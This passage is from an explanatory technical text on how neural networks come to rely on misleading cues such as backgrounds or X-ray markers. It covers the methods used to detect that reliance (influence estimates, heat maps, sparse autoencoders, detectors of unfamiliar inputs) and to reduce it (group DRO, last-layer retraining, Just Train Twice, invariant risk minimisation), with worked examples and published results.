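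Influence is harder to estimate for neural networks, because the loss has no single lowest point and its curvature involves every pair of weights. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that influence estimates for deep networks were often inaccurate. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights. It calculates how the network's output on each training example changes with each weight, compresses the resulting list of numbers by taking random combinations of them, and averages the results over several networks. Park and colleagues reported that TRAK's estimates from a handful of trained networks were as good as those of methods that needed thousands.

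Attribution produces a list of training examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. If a network mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, the most influential training pictures might all show waterbirds over water. These pictures share the water, but also the label and perhaps the lighting or the size of the bird. The method is most useful when a few unusual examples are responsible, as with the four children. It is less useful for a background that appears in thousands of pictures, because the influence is spread over all of them.

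### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. DeGrave's team used a more elaborate version, called Expected Gradients, which compares the picture x with other pictures x′:

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where φᵢ is the contribution of pixel i. The average covers many comparison pictures and many points along the way from each of them to x. In the two-input example, suppose both inputs are 4 and their average in the comparison cases is 0. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gets contributions of 2 and 2, and the model with weights (1.1, −0.1) gets 4.4 and −0.4. These are accurate accounts of the two models. But neither reveals that the correct answer depends only on x₁, which someone has to know already.

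A heat map shows where in an image a network found something useful, but not what it found. Bright colours over the lungs could mean that the network relied on signs of disease, or just that it relied on how much sharper lungs look on one hospital's machines. Lee and colleagues recount the criticism that such maps often serve as descriptive aids rather than as claims that a test could refute. DeGrave's team avoided this weakness by using its heat maps to form hypotheses, which it then tested by swapping the markers and moving the shoulders in the images.

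Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some kinds of heat map hardly changed when random numbers replaced a network's trained weights, so these maps mostly reflect the picture rather than what the network has learned. In 2022, Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut. They added artificial cues to images, including radiographs, and trained networks that provably relied on them. They then examined three kinds of explanation: heat maps, measures of a network's response to named concepts, and rankings of influential training examples.

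All of these methods were unreliable when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not. Therefore, if researchers use a heat map to find a marker they already suspect, that is weak evidence that the heat map would have led them to the marker if they had not suspected it.

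### Warnings from inside the network

Some researchers look for shortcuts in a network's internal values. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these values into a longer list of numbers, most of which are near zero for any one input. Ideally, each number corresponds to one recognisable feature.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to photographs of skin tumours. Coloured bandages appeared in half of the harmless cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 33.5% of malignant tumours next to a bandage. The team then set to zero the 1% of the autoencoder's units most strongly correlated with bandages. This raised accuracy on those tumours to about 75% without changing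 the network's weights. The increase is good evidence that the network had relied on the bandages. In AlexNet, an older network, accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 52.8%.

The method worked with as few as 25 labelled images from each group, but those labels had to show whether a bandage was present. It can therefore confirm a suspicion about a known cue, but it doesn't search for unknown ones.

The features also depend on the data that researchers use to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found using chat conversations, did not carry over when the language model read web text. They also describe a hypothetical dataset in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A unit that responds to male doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and researchers couldn't tell which from those data. The ambiguity that affects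 a network's training can therefore also affect how researchers interpret the network.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried an approach that does not require naming any feature. They treated the internal values for all pictures of one category as a cloud of points and measured its effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies in ways that matter for the task. A lower dimension makes the trained categories easier to separate, but it also predicted worse results when the team reused the networks' features to classify new categories. Low values of a second measure, called utility, also predicted worse results. Both measures were better predictors than ordinary test accuracy.

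The team then examined 20 architectures that each have two published sets of weights, an older one and a newer one with higher test accuracy. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they also did better on new categories. These measures could help someone choose between networks that look equally good. But recognising new categories is a different problem from recognising old ones against a misleading background, and a low dimension does not identify which pattern is responsible.

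### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Besides testing a network before use, developers can prepare a detector that checks each new input during use and passes unfamiliar ones to a person. A simple detector flags any input for which the network's confidence, meaning its highest probability, is low. This can fail badly far from the training data. Because a ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines, a score s of 3 might become 30 when the inputs grow tenfold, which raises the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) from 95% to almost exactly 100%. Kang's experiments suggest that unfamiliar photographs often lower a network's confidence instead, so this detector may work better for them.

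Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, accounting for how the training inputs varied together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both ranged from 0 to 10 in training but typically differed by only 0.1. The input x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 is within both ranges, but its difference of 4 is 40 times the typical difference, so a good distance measure would flag it.

It is less clear how to measure distance between images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate a picture's probability gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. Many detectors measure distance between a classifier's internal values instead of between pixels, but they can't detect a difference that the classifier has discarded. If a bird classifier represented only the background, a boat on a lake could have the same internal values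 as a waterbird on a lake. Another obstacle, Chou and colleagues point out, is that many detection methods need examples of unfamiliar inputs to set them up.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines mainly for its sickest patients, and a network learns to associate portable images with pneumonia. If the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, each new image can look just like the training images, but the use of a portable machine no longer suggests that the patient is seriously ill. Staff might notice that portable images had become more common. If the mix of inputs also stayed the same, they could discover the change only from correct answers for some of the new cases.

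A detector can also flag unfamiliar inputs that the network would handle well. For example, the two-input models still did well when both inputs grew together. An input's unfamiliarity is therefore a reason to check the prediction, but it doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is.

### Conditions with no sample and no trusted simulation

No test on existing data can establish how a network will behave under conditions that no sample or trusted simulation covers. Edited pictures and simulations can add new cases, but a test also needs the right answers for them. When a picture is edited to move a metal marker, a doctor knows that the change does not give the patient COVID-19. For the atmosphere above an ocean 4 K warmer, the only available answers come from physics-based models, so the test is only as reliable as those models.

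Before COVID-19 appeared, nobody could have measured how well an existing pneumonia network would detect it, because there were no X-rays of patients with the disease. Tests might have shown that the network relied on cloudy areas in the lungs instead of metal markers, which would have been a reason to hope that it would detect other lung infections too. But those tests could not have shown whether a new virus would cause the same cloudy areas.

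## What makes a network depend less on the accidents of its training set?

If a test shows that a network relies on a misleading cue, its developers can change the training data, the loss or the inputs. To choose the right change, they need information beyond the training examples and their labels, because these alone cannot show which cue will stay reliable.

### Why a remedy needs extra information

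Suppose a network has to choose between two answers, and two cues, A and B, each match the correct answer in 95% of the training pictures. After training, one cue still matches it 95% of the time, but the other drops to 50%. The training pictures are the same whichever cue drops, so a given training method would produce the same network. A network that follows A will be right 95% of the time if B drops but no better than guessing if A drops, and the reverse is true for one that follows B. No method can reach 95% in both cases, and more pictures from the same source would not help, since both cues would still match the answer equally often.

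Yong Lin and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2022. They showed that no method can identify the stable features in a mixed dataset without further information or assumptions.

Clark's team supplied such information by simulating atmospheres in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently. Inoculation prompting does so by naming the unwanted trait. Hiding inputs at random adds no such information, so it cannot show which of two inputs matters. Other remedies use labels for the misleading cue, an assumption about which cue a network learns first, a record of where each example came from, or knowledge of how the system works.

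### Labels for every group

In Waterbirds, labels for the bird and the background divide the pictures into four groups, which developers can balance during training. Fazla and Hashemi report a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% for ordinary training with all four groups balanced, compared with 81.2% when they balanced only landbirds against waterbirds. They also had group labels for the validation set, which can help developers stop training before the network memorises the exceptions.

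The worst-group training with which Sagawa's team reached 91.4% is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Its objective is

min_w max_g L_g(w)

where w stands for the network's weights and L_g(w) is the average loss on group g. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, give the usual algorithm. Each group has a share q_g of the total loss, and the shares start out equal. At each step, the algorithm increases the shares of groups with high losses:

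q_g ← q_g e^(ηL_g) / Σₕ qₕ e^(ηLₕ)

It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of q_g L_g over the groups. The number η controls how quickly the shares change, and Yadav's team set it to 0.01. If the four losses stayed at 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 2 for 100 steps, the shares would go from 25% each to about 9%, 9%, 22% and 60%.

Yadav and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 70.8% for ordinary training and 91.6% for group DRO. The gain was much smaller on other collections of photographs with misleading contexts. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.1% on MetaShift and from 74.9% to 76.1% on NICO++, where the gain was less than the variation between runs.

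Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, and it can lower average accuracy, as it did by 3.5 points in Sagawa's comparison on Waterbirds. It can also go wrong early in training, when a few odd pictures from a rare group may have a large influence. Yadav's team therefore began with two passes of ordinary, group-balanced training. Without those passes, worst-group accuracy fell by roughly 4.8 points.

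Last-layer retraining, the method that Kirichenko's team used, needs fewer labels. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, collect a smaller set with the same number of pictures from each group, and retrain only the last layer on it, keeping the other layers frozen. This retraining takes little computation. Yadav and colleagues report that the method has a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% on Waterbirds.

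The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the rarest of four groups has only eight pictures, the whole set has 32. Waterbirds is a favourable case, because its validation set contains 133 waterbirds over land, compared with 56 in the training set. The method works only if the earlier layers have learned the reliable feature.

### Guessing which examples are exceptions

Developers often have no group labels for the training data. Just Train Twice, a method Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to find the exceptions from a network's early errors. Developers train a first network briefly and list the training pictures it gets wrong. They then train a second network from scratch, counting each listed picture many times.

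If the first network follows the background, its errors on Waterbirds will be the 240 exceptions. Counting each exception 19 times would give them about as much influence as the 4,555 typical pictures, so the background would no longer help to predict the label. Fazla and Hashemi cite a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% for this method, compared with 81.2% for their own ordinary training. The method's developers still needed group labels for the validation set, to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to count each error.

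Early errors don't always identify the exceptions. If the first run lasts too long, a large network will fit every picture and leave no errors to list. Wrong labels also produce errors. If 2% of the typical pictures in Waterbirds had the wrong label, the list would contain about 91 mislabelled pictures alongside the 240 exceptions, and the second network would train as heavily on them as on the exceptions.

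Fazla and Hashemi worked out when early errors do reveal the exceptions, using a simplified model of a very wide network. Let α be the share of examples in which the misleading cue matches the label, and let βₛ and β_c be the strengths of the misleading and the reliable features. Early in training, the exceptions have a higher expected loss than all the typical examples if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

The misleading feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the reliable one when α is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but five times as strong when α is 60%. If it is weaker than that, an early error may just mean that the bird is hard to recognise.

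The method also assumes that the cue a network learns first is misleading. If that cue were reliable, extra training on the early errors would teach the network to use it less.

Data pruning removes training examples instead of counting some of them more often. A common approach scores each example by how far the network's output probabilities are from the correct answer, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. But a single score cannot distinguish an unusual background from an unusual bird, so Fazla and Hashemi trained two networks to measure these separately.

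They designed the first network to learn the misleading cue. After each pass through the data, they reduced the influence of examples with high losses by multiplying each example's loss by

e^(−loss / median loss)

An example with the median loss gets a factor of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets less than 0.01. The first network therefore trained mainly on examples that fit the easy cue. The team then froze this network and added its log probabilities to the second network's outputs during training. The second network had little left to learn where the first was already right, so it learned mostly from the exceptions to the easy cue.

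An example's average loss in the first network measures how poorly it fits the easy cue, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its other features are to learn. The team selected a tenth of the data by taking the examples that fitted the easy cue poorly and filling any remaining places with typical examples of varied difficulty. They then trained a new network on this selection in the ordinary way. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

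| Training | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Random tenth of the data | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest tenth, single score | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
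| Random tenth, groups balanced | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Tenth chosen with two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The Waterbirds and coloured-digit figures for group DRO, last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice come from other papers, whose training settings may differ.

Keeping the hardest tenth worked fairly well on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B it did much worse than ordinary training, so testing it only on Waterbirds would have been misleading. On Waterbirds, a random tenth with balanced groups did slightly better than the two-score method, so most of the benefit there probably comes from balance. The two-score method achieved a similar balance without group labels. With it, average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds but rose on UrbanCars-B and the coloured digits.

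### Examples from several environments

Developers sometimes know which hospital, year or camera each example came from, even if they don't know which cue is misleading. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses such sources, called environments. It looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them:

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(c∘Φ), where c minimises Lₑ(c∘Φ) in every environment e

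Φ is the part of the network that computes features, c is the final classifier that turns them into an answer, and Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition means that replacing c with a classifier fitted to any single environment would not lower the loss in that environment.

Arjovsky's team tested the method on coloured handwritten digits in two categories. A digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

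A classifier that uses one cue does best when the cue's weight equals its log odds. For colour, the best weight is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in the second, so no classifier based on colour is best in both. For shape, it is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 in both, so shape satisfies the condition. In the test environment, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 66.9%, compared with a best possible 75% from shape alone. In the training environments, invariant risk minimisation was less accurate than ordinary training, at 70.8% compared with 87.4%.

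A classifier that meets this condition exactly is hard to find, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. For each environment, the penalty is the squared slope of the loss as all the network's outputs are scaled by a common factor. The slope is zero if rescaling the outputs cannot reduce the loss in that environment.

If a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, the loss and its slope are close to zero in every environment, whichever cue the network uses, so the penalty has almost no effect.

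The method can also fail when the environments are too similar. If the background matched the bird 95% of the time in every environment, the background's best weight would be 2.94 in all of them, and the method would treat it as a stable feature. In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even for linear models, the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. Otherwise, some combination of misleading features can have the same relation to the answer in every environment. They also showed that with nonlinear features, the method can do as badly as ordinary training on test cases that differ enough from the training environments.

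Waterbirds is a single collection with no separate environments. Elliot Creager and colleagues proposed inferring environments from the errors of an ordinary network, and Fazla and Hashemi cite a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% for this method on Waterbirds. The method seems to help when compared with Yadav's figure of 70.8% for ordinary training, but not when compared with Fazla and Hashemi's figure of 81.2%.

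### How strong is ordinary training?

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz examined this problem of baselines in 2020. They tested many training methods on seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, sketches and paintings. They held out one environment for testing and gave every method the same network and the same number of attempts to find good settings. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

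Their results also depended on how they chose the settings. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored about 68% and ordinary training about 58% when they chose settings using data from the test environment. Both scored about 52% when they used only data from the training environments. The second comparison is more realistic because developers usually have no data from the environment in which they will use a network.

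Later benchmarks gave mixed results. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues collected ten datasets with real shifts between training and test data, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras and tissue images from new hospitals, and found that specialised methods seldom improved on ordinary training. In 2023, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets in which some groups were rare, and found that the methods improved worst-group accuracy for some kinds of shift but not others. When group labels were unavailable, choosing settings by the accuracy of the worst class worked surprisingly well.

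These findings are compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds, which has one strong misleading cue. The best methods there used labels for that cue or found the exceptions another way. A label such as "sketch" or "hospital 3" gives much less information about which features will fail in a new environment.

### Knowledge of how the system works

Someone who knows that a bird's background is irrelevant can change the background directly. Yadav's team used existing networks to outline the main object in each training picture, and a generative network to draw four new backgrounds around it. They trained their classifier to produce similar internal values for the same object on different backgrounds, and finished training with group DRO.

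Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds, only slightly higher than the 91.6% for group DRO alone. On MetaShift it was 81.7%, compared with 67.1%. With the new pictures but without the step that matched internal values, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than with group DRO alone. The method requires much more computing than last-layer retraining, and the team notes that it is sensitive to the quality of the generated pictures.

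Climate modellers can use physics to make a network's inputs from a new climate look more like those from the old one. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced a detailed simulation of clouds and radiation with a network, as Rasp's team did. They transformed three kinds of input so that the usual ranges would change little as the climate warmed.

The first was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Warm air can hold much more vapour, so the range of this input grows quickly with temperature. The team replaced it with relative humidity, the vapour pressure divided by the highest value possible at that temperature:

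RH ≈ (R_v/R_d) × p q / e_sat(T)

Here q is specific humidity, p is air pressure, e_sat is the highest possible vapour pressure at temperature T, and R_v/R_d ≈ 1.61 is the ratio of the gas constants for water vapour and dry air. At normal surface pressure, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 16 grams of vapour per kilogram at 25°C and 25 grams at 33°C. Training data from only the cooler climate include many examples of 80% relative humidity but may include none with 25 grams of vapour per kilogram.

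The team also replaced the temperature at each height with a measure of buoyancy, the upward push on a parcel of air that rises from near the surface:

B ≈ g (T_parcel − T) / T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature of the surrounding air and T_parcel is the parcel's temperature at that height. If the parcel and its surroundings both warm by 4 K, the difference between them stays the same. The third input was the heat that evaporation carries into the air. The team divided it by how much more vapour the air near the surface could hold, which leaves a quantity that depends mostly on the wind.

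The team tested the networks on simulated planets whose surfaces were 4 K colder or warmer than in a reference climate. Some planets were covered in water and others had continents. The table gives the mean squared error in W² m⁻⁴. The last column is for networks that also had dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a layer that rescales the inputs.

| Trained on → tested on | Linear formula, original inputs | Network, original inputs | Network, transformed inputs | Transformed inputs and dropout |
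|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet → warm ocean planet | 759 | 2,167 | 422 | 483 |
| Warm ocean planet → cold ocean planet | 328 | 386 | 199 | 210 |
| Cold Earth-like planet → warm Earth-like planet | 508 | 709 | 292 | 346 |
| Cold ocean planet → cold Earth-like planet | 242 | 1,098 | 297 | 224 |
| Warm ocean planet → warm Earth-like planet | 507 | 1,354 | 1,241 | 567 |
| Cold Earth-like planet → cold ocean planet | 299 | 247 | 312 | 229 |

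When the climate warmed by 8 K, the transformation reduced the error on the ocean planet by about four-fifths, from 2,167 to 422. A network trained on the warm planet had an error of about 360. With the original inputs, training longer on the cold planet made the network do worse on the warm one.

The transformation helped less when the kind of planet changed. It barely reduced the error when the networks moved from the warm ocean planet to the warm Earth-like one, and a simple linear formula did better there than any of the networks. It raised the error from 247 to 312 when they moved from the cold Earth-like planet to the cold ocean planet. The scaling for evaporation is known to work less well over land. Dropout helped in all three tests that changed the kind of planet, but slightly increased the error in the three that changed only the temperature.

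The method requires an expert to find a suitable transformation for each input, and even plausible ones can fail. Beucler and colleagues also tried the gap between actual and maximum humidity, but its range still grew with warming. They didn't rank the candidates by theory alone, but used a simulation 4 K warmer than the training climate. They tested the networks only on stored data, not inside a climate model, where errors can build up.

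### Eight examples of each exception

Researchers have tested many remedies only on datasets with hundreds of exceptions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods on datasets with far fewer. Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group. These datasets included artificial squares, faces and tissue samples. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and naturally imbalanced.

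Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that use explanations of a network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in which a network's internal values change when the misleading cue is present, then removes differences between images along that direction.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and adds a penalty to the loss if the output changes along it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

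The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the study's results with correct group labels. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | Average group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Datasets with higher average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 22.3 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 | 8 of 9 |
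| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 9 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 8 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 8 of 9 |

CFKD had the best averages, but it had the advantage of a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000. Bender is one of the method's inventors, so an independent test would be useful.

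The study's setup put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, and they reused training images for last-layer retraining. Most networks already classified those images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On the follicle images, the network still made mistakes on the balanced set, which had 93 images per group, and last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

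Two validation images per rare group are also too few for choosing settings. A network that is right half the time on a rare group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right. In the study, the settings that did best in validation were sometimes poor choices for the test images.

### Cues that nobody has labelled

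Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heat maps of the networks' decisions. This worked almost perfectly for the artificial squares, where the cue was background brightness. For faces, where the cue for blond hair was gender, they could not obtain usable labels, and the clusters often followed background colour instead. In one set of tissue images, the clusters followed a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

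Those accidental patterns may also have been misleading cues, but the study had no labels to measure their effect. Any remedy that targets a known cue has the same problem with cues that nobody has labelled. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues tested networks on pictures of cars with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. If developers had labelled only the backgrounds, the worst-group accuracy they measured could have improved while the network came to depend more on the objects.
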